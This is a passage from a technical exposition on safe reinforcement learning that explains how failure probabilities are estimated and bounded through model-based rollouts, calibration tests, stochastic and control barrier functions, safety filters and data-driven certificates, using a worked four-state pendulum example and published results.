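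The calculation starts with a normal distribution over the start state and passes it through the policy and the model to get a distribution for the next state. This new distribution is generally not normal, so the method replaces it with a normal one that has the same mean and variance, and repeats the process up to the horizon. At each step t it computes qₜ, the probability that the state is in the safe set. For example, if the predicted pendulum angle has a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the limit at −0.8 is three standard deviations away and qₜ is 0.9987. The estimated safety probability is the product

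Q ≈ q₁ · q₂ · … · q_T.

Every part of this has a formula, including the effect of each policy parameter on Q, so training can increase Q directly. If Q is above a threshold, here 0.9, the policy runs on the real system and the new data improve the model. Otherwise, the program puts more weight on safety and trains the policy again.

The product treats the steps as independent. In the four-state example, with a rod that stays down once it has fallen, it counts the same fall again at every later step and gives 0.865 over 10 steps, while the true value is 0.9677. The normal approximation can also be inaccurate. If a car will cross a junction either well before or well after another car, a single bell curve puts much of the probability in between, where they would collide. Both errors make the estimate too cautious, but a distribution with more extreme outcomes than the bell curve would make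 it too optimistic. The model also assumes smooth motion, which is doubtful when a foot hits the ground.

Polymenakos and colleagues tested the method on such a junction, with up to 15 trials in each of 48 training runs. It had 30 collisions in 526 trials, or 5.7 percent, within the permitted 10 percent. A version with a fixed safety penalty and no check had 614 collisions in 720 trials when the penalty was small and 32 when it was ten times larger. The larger penalty was slightly safer per trial than the check, so the check's main benefit was that nobody had to find the right penalty. In one training run the program never found a policy that passed the check, so it made no trials.

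On a harder task, a simulated swimming robot with limits on its joint angles, an average of 1.0 episodes in 10 violated the limits. This equals the permitted rate, even though every policy had passed with a predicted risk below 10 percent. Either many of the policies had predicted risks just under 10 percent, or the model somewhat underestimated the risk. Unlike a discounted critic, Q estimates the safety probability over the correct horizon, but its accuracy depends on the model's.

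### Testing predictions on fresh rollouts

Calibration means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. To check it, an evaluator freezes the policy and the critic, starts fresh runs from states with similar predictions, and counts the failures. If 200 runs start from states with a predicted risk of about 5 percent, about 10 should fail. If 30 fail, the critic underestimates the risk from those states. For a discounted critic, each failed run has to count as γᵀ instead of 1. Otherwise, the effect of discounting will look like a training error. Each run should contribute only one state, because states along the same run share its outcome. Checking very small predictions still takes thousands of runs.

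Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, tested a critic that classifies each action as feasible or infeasible. It had learned from a fixed set of recorded runs. They ran the finished policy in new episodes and checked whether a violation followed each step:

| Task | Steps before a violation classified as feasible | Safe steps classified as infeasible |
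|---|---|---|
| Drone, running | 25.7% | 32.4% |
| Car, circling | 12.5% | 21.9% |
| Four-legged robot, circling | 22.1% | 31.2% |

For the drone, these rates and the share of correct "feasible" labels imply that a violation followed only about one in four "infeasible" labels. Some of the false alarms may reflect real danger that the policy then avoided. The missed violations are stronger evidence of errors by the critic. Two other tasks had no violations in 20,000 steps each, so their miss rates could not be measured.

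Limited data did not always lead to violations in these experiments. Keswani and colleagues retrained their method on only the 20 percent of recorded runs with the lowest cost, which left little information about the boundary. The resulting policies had zero cost on all three tasks tested, but the loss of information made a hopping robot overcautious, and its return fell from 0.83 with the full data to 0.27.

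Some tests check only the order of the predictions. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.773 between a critic's predictions and the discounted safety cost that followed. This is good evidence that the critic can identify the more dangerous states, which is what the method uses it for. The correlation does not support any particular probability, because it would be the same if every prediction were divided by ten.

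A guarantee must come from something other than the critic's training. *Certify, Then Select* (2026) uses a critic only to choose among short action sequences that have already passed a separate safety check, so even a completely wrong critic cannot make a certified step unsafe. The check predicts the paths of the robot and a moving hazard, and keeps a margin between them. To set the margin, the method scores n fresh episodes by how far the hazard strayed from its forecast, and takes the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. With 199 episodes and ε = 0.05, this is the 190th smallest.

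The chance of a violation over a whole episode is at most ε plus the chance that the robot departs from its predicted motion, provided that the system starts in a safe state, the hazard does not react to the robot, and future episodes resemble the calibration episodes. This probability is taken over both the calibration data and the new episode, so the bound has no separate confidence level. The calibration does not measure how often the robot departs from its predicted motion. With ε = 0.05, departures in 3 percent of episodes would raise the bound to 0.08.

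## Barrier functions and the bound they give

A barrier function assigns a number to every state, low where runs start and high where they have failed. If the number rises only slowly on average, few runs can reach the high values within the horizon, which limits the failure probability. The method needs no rollouts. *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2022) describes the method's main benefit as turning a question about behavior over time into conditions on single states, each involving at most one step of the system.

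### The conditions and the proof

Once the policy is fixed, the closed-loop system moves from s to s′ with probability P(s′ | s). In the version that Majumdar and colleagues use, a function B that is never negative is a barrier function if there are constants η, ν and c, with ν > η ≥ 0 and c ≥ 0, such that

B(s) ≤ η at the start,

B(s) ≥ ν in every unsafe state,

average of B(s′) − B(s) ≤ c from every state s.

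The probability that the system enters the unsafe set within T steps is then at most

(η + cT) / ν.

To prove this, we follow B along a run and freeze its value when the run first enters the unsafe set. Otherwise, a rod that crossed the forbidden line at step 4 and swung back by step 10 would end with a low value, and we would not count its failure.

The average of B over all runs is at most η at the start. At each step, B rises by at most c on average in runs that are still going and doesn't change in frozen runs, so the average after T steps is at most η + cT.

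The last step is Markov's inequality. Every failed run has a frozen value of at least ν, and no run has a value below zero, so if a fraction q of runs fail, the average is at least qν. Since the average is at most η + cT, q is at most (η + cT)/ν.

The proof does not depend on how B behaves after a failure, so Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, impose the growth condition only on the safe set. Majumdar and colleagues credit the bound to the control theorist Harold Kushner, who published it in 1967. Stephen Prajna and co-authors developed barrier certificates into a safety verification method in the 2000s.

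### The four-state system as a linear program

Multiplying B by a constant multiplies η, ν and c by the same constant and leaves the bound unchanged, so we can set ν = 1. For the four-state system, the growth condition becomes

0.9 · B(0) + 0.1 · B(1) − B(0) ≤ c

0.8 · B(0) + 0.2 · B(2) − B(1) ≤ c

0.8 · B(1) + 0.2 · B(3) − B(2) ≤ c

with B(0) = η and B(3) = 1. We want the values that make η + 10c as small as possible. Both the conditions and the target are linear in the unknowns, so this is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves reliably even with many thousands of unknowns.

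This problem can be solved by hand. In the best solution, B(0) = 0 and all three conditions hold with equality. The first condition then gives B(1) = 10c, and the second gives B(2) = 55c. The third becomes 8c + 0.2 − 55c = c, so c = 0.2/48, or about 0.00417.

| State | B | Average of B after one step | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| 1 | 0.0417 | 0.0458 | 0.0042 |
| 2 | 0.2292 | 0.2333 | 0.0042 |
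| 3 | 1 | (run has ended) | |

The failure probability over 10 steps is therefore at most 10 × 0.00417 = 0.0417, which certifies that the policy stays safe with probability at least 95.8 percent. The exact failure probability is 0.0323, so the policy stays safe with probability 96.8 percent.

Nearly all of the 0.0094 gap comes from runs that are still safe after 10 steps but are in state 1 or 2. Their B is above zero, so the bound counts each as a small fraction of a failure. The remaining 0.0005 arises because the bound adds c at every step, even for runs that have already ended.

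The value of c is 1/240, and 240 steps is the average time to failure from state 0. The best bound for this system is thus the horizon divided by the average time to failure. It grows in a straight line, while the true failure probability levels off:

| Horizon | Bound | Exact failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.042 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.208 | 0.182 |
| 100 | 0.417 | 0.338 |
| 200 | 0.833 | 0.565 |
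| 240 | 1 | 0.633 |

From 240 steps on, the bound is at least 1, which makes it useless because no probability exceeds 1. No other choice of B helps, because the linear program has already found the best one.

A barrier that changes with the number of steps left can give a tighter bound than a fixed one. If B is the failure probability Fₙ from the recursion, its average does not grow and the bound is exact. But finding that B requires solving the recursion, which the barrier was supposed to avoid. Laurenti and Lahijanian show that the usual barrier bound is an approximation to this same recursion that uses one constant c in place of the growth at every state and step.

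### A weak bound can come from a poor barrier

For the same system, the evenly spaced values B = 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 satisfy the conditions with c = 0.033, so the bound over 10 steps is 0.33, eight times the best one. Setting B to 0 in all safe states and 1 in state 3 gives an even looser bound of 2, because the growth from state 2 is then 0.2. The policy and its failure probability of 0.0323 are the same in all three cases.

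Laurenti and Lahijanian report a similar spread for a system with a single state variable. At each step, the state moves by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. It starts between −0.25 and 0.25 and has to stay between −1 and 1 for 10 steps. The true safety probability is 0.9884. They compared the lower bounds from several kinds of barrier:

| Barrier | Lower bound on the safety probability |
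|---|---|
| 0 on the safe set, 1 outside | 0 |
| Polynomial of degree 2 | 0.001 |
| Polynomial of degree 4 | 0.8275 |
| Polynomial of degree 8 | 0.8379 |
| Polynomial of degree 12 or 16 | 0.8386 |
| Neural network, two layers of 32 units | 0.802 |

The best of these bounds the failure probability at 16 percent, about 14 times the true value. Raising the degree from 12 to 16 did not improve the bound, so the shape of the polynomial was no longer the problem. Laurenti and Lahijanian attribute the remaining looseness to c, which has to cover the worst point of the safe set even if runs rarely go there. Near the edge, a single step can easily take the state outside, and the bound counts that risk at every step, even when the run is in the middle of the set.

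Dividing the safe set into small cells and using the worst point of each cell in the recursion avoids the single constant. This gave a lower bound of 0.975 with cells 0.02 wide, but only 0.751 with cells 0.1 wide, which is worse than most of the barriers gave. The bound approaches the true value as the cells shrink. Like the earlier grids, this method is practical only for systems with few state variables.

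A high certified safety probability is therefore good evidence that a policy is safe, but a low one is only weak evidence that it is unsafe. Showing that a policy is unsafe requires a lower bound on the failure probability, which these conditions do not provide. *Safe Control in the Presence of Stochastic Uncertainties* (2021) points out that when a controller chooses actions under a constraint based on an overcautious bound, it may have no permitted action.

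### Bounds for an unlimited run

If c = 0, the expected next value of B is never above its present value, and the bound is η/ν for any horizon. The sequence of values B takes along a run is then called a supermartingale.

The four-state system has no useful barrier of this kind, because all its runs eventually fail and a bound that holds for all time has to be 1. Suppose instead that the rod can catch on a latch when it is upright. From state 0, it now latches for good with probability 0.1, leans with probability 0.1 and stays in state 0 with probability 0.8. Let B be 0 for the latched rod, 1/22 in state 0, 1/11 in state 1, 3/11 in state 2 and 1 in state 3. From state 0, the average of B after one step is 0.8/22 + 0.1/11 = 1/22, which is the current value of B. The average also equals the current value in states 1 and 2. The probability that a rod starting in state 0 ever crosses the line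 is therefore at most 1/22, or about 4.5 percent.

The latch makes this possible because it lets runs reach a state where they are no longer at risk. A real policy needs something equivalent, such as a region around the upright position where the disturbances are too weak to push the rod out.

### Control barrier functions choose actions

Kushwaha and Biron classify reinforcement learning methods that use barrier functions by the function's role. These roles include verifying a finished controller, filtering its actions, and forming part of the reward. The barrier functions above are used for verification.

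A control barrier function h usually has the opposite sign, positive inside the safe set and negative outside. In discrete time and without randomness, it has to satisfy the following condition: from every safe state, there is at least one action after which

h(next state) ≥ ρ · h(present state),

where ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. A controller that always picks such an action can approach the boundary but never cross it, since h after k steps is still at least ρᵏ times its starting value. The guarantee depends on the controller actually picking those actions. That a suitable action exists in every state is no evidence that a given neural network takes it.

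A safety filter enforces the choice. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, describe a simple case in which the policy proposes a velocity for a robot. The filter looks for the velocity v that is closest to the proposal and satisfies the barrier condition:

minimize ‖v − v_policy‖² subject to ∇h · v ≥ −α h.

The gradient ∇h points in the direction in which h rises fastest, and α sets how quickly the robot may approach the boundary. For example, let h be the distance to an obstacle and let α be 2 per second. The robot may approach at no more than 2 metres per second when it is 1 metre away, and 1 metre per second when it is half a metre away. If the policy proposes 3 metres per second toward the obstacle and 1 metre per second sideways at a distance of 1 metre, the filter reduces the 3 to 2 and leaves the sideways motion unchanged. With only one constraint, the filtered action has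 a simple formula that is fast enough to apply in thousands of simulated robots at once.

This condition applies to continuous time, but a computer updates the velocity at intervals. Yang and colleagues prove that h can then fall below zero, but by at most an amount that approaches zero as the interval shrinks.

Random disturbances weaken the guarantee further, because there may be no action that is certain to satisfy the condition. Airaldi and colleagues require it to hold only with high probability at each step, and use the union bound to cover the whole run. Their method requires a known model and sampled disturbances, and assumes that the controller always finds a permitted action. They note that in practice designers often turn such hard constraints into soft ones, which a controller can violate for a penalty.

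A barrier penalty in the reward is weaker than either, because it implies no bound on the failure probability. It lowers the reward as the state gets close to the boundary, and training balances this penalty against the rest of the reward. This can still make a policy much safer.

### Filtering changes the system under evaluation

A filter between the policy and the motor is part of the closed-loop system, so an evaluator has to know whether the filter will run on the real machine. Suppose that in the four-state example a filter acts whenever the rod is near the line, and cuts the chance of crossing it in state 2 from 0.2 to 0.05. The failure probability over 10 steps then falls from 0.0323 for the policy alone to 0.0083 for the policy with its filter.

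A certificate can also give a loose bound if it was computed for a different system. The old values of B remain valid with the filter in place, because the filter only reduces growth from state 2. But growth from state 0 is unchanged, so the bound remains 0.0417 even though the system now fails about a quarter as often. Solving the linear program again for the filtered system gives a bound of 0.0108.

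*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) was an early work to combine such a filter with deep reinforcement learning. The designer supplies a rough model of the system, and a Gaussian process learns the model's errors from data. At each step, the filter finds the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition for every model error within the Gaussian process's confidence interval. If the motor is too weak for any correction to work, the filter may violate the condition, but a very large penalty on the violation keeps the state as close to the safe set as possible.

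In one test, a pendulum had to stay within 1 radian of upright, and the rough model overstated its mass and length by 40 percent. With the filter, the pendulum never left the permitted range during training. Without the filter, it left the range by a wide margin under both DDPG and TRPO, a predecessor of PPO. In a second test, a program controlled the fourth of five cars in a line and had to keep it at least 2 metres from the cars ahead and behind. There were no violations with the filter, while almost all trials without it had collisions, even late in training.

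The theorem behind the filter holds with probability 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that the true model error lies outside the range the Gaussian process predicts. This probability measures confidence in the model, not the share of runs that stay safe. A range of two standard deviations covers the error at a single state with probability 95 percent, but the filter needs the range to cover the error at every state a run visits.

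Cheng and colleagues also assume that the designer provides a safe set that the controller can stay in. Their pendulum's motor could apply up to 15 newton-metres of torque. Holding the rod still at 1 radian takes about 4 newton-metres, so the standard pendulum's motor, which is limited to 2, could not have kept the rod inside the set whatever the filter did.

The controller used in these experiments was the sum of three parts: the trained policy, a network that imitated the filter's earlier corrections, and the current filter. By the end of training on the pendulum, the filter had stopped intervening, which suggests that the other two parts together had become safe without it, at least in the states they visited.

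### Policies that have learned to rely on a filter

Yang and colleagues tested what happens when the filter is switched off. A simulated point robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls in 1,000 random layouts. They trained some policies with a filter, some with a barrier term in the reward, some with both and some with neither.

| Training | Goals reached with the filter on | Goals reached with no filter |
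|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with only a filter did worse than the policy with no safety training. This is probably because the filter had always corrected actions that would cause a collision, so the policy was never penalized for proposing them. Adding the reward term discourages such proposals by penalizing the policy whenever the filter corrects one.

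The case for training with both the filter and the reward term, then removing the filter, is less clear. The difference between 92.7 and 91.9 percent is smaller than the sampling error for 1,000 layouts. The difference was larger when the robot's motion had random disturbances, at 91.7 percent for both together and 87.6 percent for the reward term alone. Yang and colleagues want to remove the filter because a humanoid's state estimates are noisy and its computing power is limited. On a Unitree G1 robot, their policy trained with both climbed stairs 0.3 metres high without a filter, while a policy without the safety training stumbled on them. Those runs show that the policy can do the task, but removing the filter also removes the guarantee it provided.

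*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) keeps the filter permanently and tries to make it less restrictive. It builds a control barrier function indirectly from a backup policy, because finding one for a complicated system is hard. The method starts with a small region around a steady state, such as hovering, in which a simple linear controller provably keeps the system safe. The backup policy then learns to reach this region quickly from elsewhere without entering the unsafe set.

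At each step, the filter simulates the backup policy from the current state. It permits only actions that leave a safe route back to the small region, and among those it chooses the one closest to the action the task policy proposes. The backup network does not have to be proven safe, because the filter checks its route in advance. A poor backup policy makes the permitted region smaller but does not make the system unsafe.

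They tested the method on two tasks whose target path deliberately leaves the safe set. In one, a simulated vehicle had to follow a path that swung 2.5 metres to either side while staying within 1.8 metres of the centre line. In the other, a drone with 10 state variables had to fly a vertical loop that reached 3.5 metres, under a ceiling at 3 metres. Each method trained ten policies, and each policy ran for 1,000 episodes:

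| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: sideways error | Drone: safe episodes | Drone: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned backup policy | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |
| Hand-designed backup policy | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| SAC, high penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| SAC, low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |

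The high-penalty policy was thus almost as safe as the filtered one, but it followed the path less closely, and no proof covers it. On the vehicle task, counting failures could not distinguish them because neither failed in 1,000 episodes. That result gives each policy an upper bound of 0.3 percent on its failure probability at 95 percent confidence, regardless of how the policy works. The theorem for the filtered policies rules out any failure in the modelled system, provided the backup policy can recover from the start state.

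When Yun and colleagues removed the filter from the trained drone controller, it was safe in 0 percent of episodes. The task policy had learned to track the forbidden part of the loop and rely on the filter to enforce the ceiling. When they instead trained the controller without the filter and added it afterward, safety was again 100 percent but tracking errors were 41 to 45 percent larger, so training with the filter improved tracking but not safety.

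The proof requires a known model or simulator without randomness. It also assumes that the filter checks the whole backup route. In practice, the program checks the route at a finite number of moments, which is enough only if the motion between them is smooth and the controller updates quickly. Yun and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a physical robot.

### Checking a neural barrier over a whole region

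To certify a neural policy under random disturbances without a filter constraining it, an evaluator must find a B that satisfies the conditions at every state. For polynomial systems, convex optimization can find a polynomial B. Neural policies are not polynomial, so researchers usually make B a neural network too. It is easy to train this network to satisfy the conditions at sampled states, but the bound requires them to hold at all the states in between.

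Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, solve this for policies that must reach a target region without entering the unsafe set. Their certificate is a "reach-avoid supermartingale", a non-negative function V that is

at most 1 at the start,

at least 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe set,

and falls by at least some ε > 0 on average at each step, from every state outside the target where V is no more than 1/(1 − p).

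With probability at least p, the system then reaches the target and avoids the unsafe set on the way, with no limit on the number of steps. The avoidance part follows from the bound η/ν with η = 1 and ν = 1/(1 − p). For p = 0.95, V must be at least 20 times as high on the unsafe set as at the start. The steady fall forces the system to arrive, since V cannot keep falling by ε forever without becoming negative. In the example with the latch, dividing B by its starting value gives 1 at the start and 22 at the forbidden line. The condition on ε requires a slightly steeper function, so p can come as close as we like to 21/22, or about 0.955.

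The verifier checks the average fall on a grid of states. It uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Let L_f, L_π and L_V be these constants for the dynamics, the policy and V, and let every state lie within a distance τ of some grid point. Moving from a grid point to a nearby state changes V by at most L_V τ. It changes the action by at most L_π τ, hence the next state by at most L_f (1 + L_π) τ, and the average of V at the next state by at most L_V times that. If V falls on average by more than

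τ · L_V · ( L_f (1 + L_π) + 1 )

at every grid point where the condition applies, it therefore falls everywhere in between. For instance, with L_f = 1, L_π = 2, L_V = 10 and τ = 0.01, V has to fall by more than 0.4 at each grid point.

When V is a neural network, its average over disturbances has no closed-form formula. The verifier divides the range of disturbances into intervals, uses interval arithmetic to compute an upper bound on V for each, and averages these bounds, weighted by the probabilities of the intervals. It also uses interval arithmetic to check the start and unsafe conditions over whole cells. If a check fails, the program adds the states where it failed to the training data, trains both networks further, and repeats the checks on a finer grid. It stops when it finds a proof, or returns "unknown" after three hours.

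The highest verified safety probabilities on three small tasks were 93.3 percent for a system with two variables, 92.1 percent for a pendulum with random disturbances, and 90.4 percent for steering between obstacles. These are lower bounds, so the policies may be considerably safer.

The method worked less well on policies it could not change. Žikelić and colleagues tried to certify policies as they stood after a short period of PPO training, and failed on all three tasks. When the method could adjust the policy along with V, it verified probabilities of 96.7 percent for the two-variable system and 80.9 percent for obstacle avoidance, but failed again on the pendulum. The original policies may well have been unsafe, given their short training, but the failures do not prove it. The successful certificates apply only to the adjusted policies. An outside evaluator who has to judge a finished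 policy cannot adjust it, so certification is harder for them than for the developer.

As with the recursion, the number of grid points is the main obstacle to handling larger systems. Large Lipschitz constants require a finer grid, and with five variables, halving the spacing multiplies the number of points by 32. Žikelić and colleagues therefore penalize large constants in training, which favours smoother policies and certificates.

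Later work has improved the training of certificates without removing this obstacle. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) treats systems with continuous random disturbances and builds the conditions into training as bounds over whole regions. An earlier method trained on samples and then checked the result by dividing up the state space. The newer method outperformed it on examples that included a pendulum with a pre-trained controller, but its training still reached only five dimensions. Laurenti and Lahijanian write that the computation needed to prove a neural barrier valid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does for grids. Yun and colleagues' drone has ten variables, but their method proves safety in advance only for a small region, simulates the rest as it goes, and allows no randomness.

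All of these proofs also depend on knowing the dynamics. With the worn bearing from the earlier example, the chance of crossing from state 2 rises to 0.3, and the failure probability over 10 steps rises to 0.0476, above the certified limit of 0.0417. The proof was valid, but one of its inputs was wrong. With the correct transition probabilities, the same B grows by 0.1 from state 2, and its bound over 10 steps is 1.

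## Barrier functions learned from data

An evaluator who does not know the transition probabilities can estimate them from recorded moves and build a barrier on the estimates. For the four-state system, we can try this with the same 200 runs that included 6 failures. A batch of that size contains about 1,763 moves from state 0, 182 from state 1 and 32 from state 2. Suppose the moves toward the forbidden line were these:

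| From | Moves recorded | Moves toward the line | Upper limit on the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,763 | 176 | 0.116 |
| 1 | 182 | 36 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 32 | 6 | 0.379 |

Each limit is a Clopper–Pearson bound with an error rate of 1.67 percent, so all three hold together with 95 percent confidence. The bound assumes a fixed number of moves from each state, which is not quite true here. With these limits in place of the true probabilities, the best barrier in the linear program has values 0, 0.104, 0.432 and 1, and c is 0.0121. The failure probability over 10 steps is then at most 0.121, compared with a bound of 0.042 from the true probabilities.

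Counting the 6 failures in the same runs gave a bound of 0.058 at the same confidence, less than half the barrier's bound. The barrier's bound is looser because it needs a limit on the growth from every state, and 32 moves leave the chance of crossing from state 2 very uncertain. But the barrier also covers start states that no run used. From state 1, for example, the failure probability is at most 0.104 + 0.121 = 0.225. In *LUCID*, Casablanca, Schön and colleagues (2025) reject plain simulation because it lacks this coverage.

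A real pendulum almost never returns to exactly the same angle and velocity, so the data contain at most one move from each state. That move gives a single value of B at the next state, but the growth condition applies to the average, so the evaluator has to estimate the average using data from similar states. Any error in the resulting c is multiplied by the number of steps. If ν is 1, an error of 0.001 adds 0.01 to the bound over 10 steps and 1 over 1,000 steps.

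### What data alone cannot rule out

Suppose the pendulum's bearing has a worn spot at one exact angle that throws the rod past the safety limit. A sample of 2,000 moves could easily miss it. When an evaluator counts failures, the spot affects the result only as often as runs hit it. But the barrier condition has to hold at every state, so an evaluator who checks it from samples needs some assumption that rules out such spots.

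The system's motion is usually assumed to have a known Lipschitz constant, as in the grid check of Žikelić and colleagues. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021) replaces the unknown dynamics in the barrier conditions with sampled transitions and solves the resulting convex program. It then derives how many samples are enough for the solution to hold at all states with a chosen confidence. Casablanca and colleagues describe the datasets this method needs as exponentially large.

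Wu and colleagues assume that only the disturbance distribution is unknown, which makes the data much more informative. A program can use the equations of motion to calculate where a recorded gust of wind would have taken the rod from any state, so every gust provides information about the whole state space. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* makes the same assumption. Its robust invariant set, the region that the state never leaves, depends on which disturbances are possible but not on how often they occur. The paper also proves that if every disturbance in a bounded range can occur, the system has some chance of staying in a bounded safe set forever only if that set contains a robust invariant set.

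*PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) treats guarantees over many steps as generally infeasible for a system whose equations and constants are both unknown, and offers guarantees only for the next step. Reinforcement learning usually deals with such systems. Researchers have nevertheless tried to obtain barriers for them by learning a model of the system, averaging over similar transitions, or working with whole trajectories.

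### A learned model and a soft barrier

Wang and colleagues published an early method of this type in 2022. They learn a model of the environment with the form

next state = G(s, π(s)) + Σ(s) · W,

where W is random noise. One neural network, G, predicts where the policy's action will take the system, and another, Σ, sets the size of the random disturbance in each state. Training adjusts both networks so that the recorded trajectories become as likely as possible under the model.

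To estimate the average of B after one step, a program needs many next states from the same state. It can get them from the model, which it can start in any state as many times as needed. A run of the real system provides only one next state for each state, and the program usually cannot return the system to the middle of a run to sample more.

The program trains the model, the barrier and the policy together. It records runs of the current policy, uses them to update the model, and then simulates new runs in the model. Using the simulated runs, it adjusts the barrier to satisfy its conditions better, and adjusts the policy to earn more simulated reward and to make the barrier conditions easier to satisfy. Because the model is differentiable, the program can calculate how each policy parameter affects B at later steps, so the barrier helps to make the policy safer as well as to evaluate it.

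The method uses barriers with c = 0 and ν = 1, so a valid barrier would limit the failure probability in the model to η. Checking the barrier conditions at every state would be very hard, so training minimizes the sum of three sample averages:

- the mean of B over sampled start states,
- the mean of 1 − B over sampled unsafe states,
- the mean growth of B over sampled states.

Averaging the conditions over the sample makes the barrier "soft" and can invalidate the bound. In the four-state system, let B be 0 in states 0 and 1, 0.25 in state 2 and 1 in state 3. The growth is 0 from state 0, +0.05 from state 1 and −0.05 from state 2. If the sample contains each safe state equally often, the mean growth is zero, so the averaged conditions hold with η = 0. The policy would appear perfectly safe over any horizon, although it fails in 3.2 percent of ten-step runs and in every run that lasts long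 enough. If the conditions must instead hold in every state, the same B needs c = 0.05 and gives a valid bound of 0.5 on the failure probability over 10 steps.

The averaging does less harm when the sampled states come from complete runs that stop at the first failure. The rises and falls of B along a run then mostly cancel, leaving the difference between B's final and starting values. The B in the example would not pass the check, because some runs end in state 3. Wang and colleagues take their states from simulated runs, but the check then does little more than count failures in the model.

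The theorem shows that, as the number of recorded runs goes to infinity, the failure probability in the real environment is at most η, provided that B satisfies the conditions exactly in the model and the data come to cover the whole state space. It gives no bound for a finite number of runs.

For finite data, Wang and colleagues propose a "practical" bound. They run the finished policy in both the environment and the model, and record the largest distance Δ between corresponding states. They then enlarge the unsafe set by Δ in every direction, train a new barrier for the larger set, and take the highest value of B along the simulated runs as the bound on the failure probability. For example, if the pendulum model were off by at most 0.05 radians, the forbidden region would begin at −0.75 instead of −0.8.

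This makes the bound more cautious but does not prove it, because Δ is the largest gap in one finite sample. A later run could have a larger gap, and the bound has no confidence level that accounts for this. The new barrier also satisfies its conditions only on average. In the published tests, B sometimes rose along a trajectory, which Wang and colleagues attribute to errors in the model and to states that training had not covered. Simulation did not contradict any of the reported bounds, but counting failures in simulated runs would often have given a tighter one. For a pole on a cart, the practical bound was 86.6 percent safety on average, while every simulated run was safe. 500 runs without a failure are enough to support a bound of 99.4 percent.

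The method also assumes smooth motion, which excludes robots whose feet strike the ground. Training took about 8 hours for the cart and a day for a simulated rocket or drone with 13 state variables.

### Kernel-based safe exploration

Majumdar and colleagues use recorded transitions directly, without a neural model. Their method, kernel-based safe exploration (KBSE), relies on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two states are:

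k(s, s′) = exp( −‖s − s′‖² / 2σ² ).

The kernel is 1 for identical states, 0.61 for states a distance σ apart, and close to 0 for states much farther apart. The barrier is a weighted sum of similarities to N recorded states,

B(s) = α₁ k(s, s₁) + … + α_N k(s, s_N).

To find the weights, the program labels each recorded state as safe or unsafe and fits B to the labels by linear regression, with a penalty on large weights. It then sets η to the value of B at the start state and ν to the lowest value of B on the unsafe set.

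This regression does not account for how the system moves. With labels of 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe, a perfect fit in the four-state example would be 0 in all three safe states and 1 in state 3. That was the worst of the barriers tried earlier, with a bound of 2 over 10 steps. A smooth kernel does better than a perfect fit because B rises gradually as the state approaches the unsafe set, but the regression does not optimize that rise for the bound. B can also go below zero, and the proof of the bound needs it to be non-negative. Adding a constant to B would fix this but increase η.

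The program next estimates the average of B after an action a in state s. It uses a conditional mean embedding, which in practice is a weighted sum over the recorded next states:

estimated average = w₁(s, a) · B(s₁′) + … + w_N(s, a) · B(s_N′).

The weights are largest for transitions that began in a similar state with a similar action. To predict B after a small torque at −0.7 radians, for example, the program mainly uses what happened after small torques near that angle.

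The estimate needs a margin for error. Majumdar and colleagues show that it differs from the true average by at most ε · ‖B‖ if the estimated embedding is within ε of the true one. The norm ‖B‖ is large when B has high values or changes steeply. For N samples and a chance ζ that the margin is too small, they give

ε = ( 1 + √( 2 log(1/ζ) ) ) / √N.

The program adds ε · ‖B‖ to the estimated growth before computing c, and the usual formula (η + cT)/ν then gives the bound. Setting ζ to 0.00001 gives the stated confidence of 99.999 percent.

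This formula does not account for the number of state variables or the complexity of the motion. It has the form of a standard result for estimating one distribution from N independent draws, but KBSE must estimate a different distribution of next states for every state and action. Using the formula here implies that 2,000 transitions of a humanoid with 376 state variables are as informative as 2,000 transitions of a pendulum.

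KBSE also corrects actions during training. It fits a linear model to the last 500 transitions and searches for the action closest to the policy's choice that would bring B below ν at the next state. In the published algorithm, however, it does this only when the current state is already in the unsafe set. A falling pendulum is therefore not corrected at −0.79 radians, but is pushed back at −0.81, where it is already in the unsafe set. The correction shortens violations, but the run already counts as a failure under the definition of the safety probability.

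### Checking the KBSE guarantee

The barrier theorem requires the growth of B to stay below c under the actions that the evaluated policy takes. Majumdar and colleagues prove a weaker condition for estimated averages, that every state has some action that keeps the growth below c. As with a control barrier function, this does not show that the trained network takes that action.

Suppose in state 2 of the example the motor has a gentle action, with a 0.2 chance of crossing the line, and a violent one, with a 0.9 chance. The bound of 0.042 from the previous section would not change, because a suitable action exists, but a policy that always chose the violent action would fail within 10 steps with probability 0.128. Since the condition does not depend on the policy, the same data would give the same bound for a trained network and an untrained one.

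There is a further problem with the formula for c, which has to cover the growth at the worst state. The printed formula takes the largest value over actions but the smallest over states:

c = min over s, max over a, of ( estimated growth + margin ).

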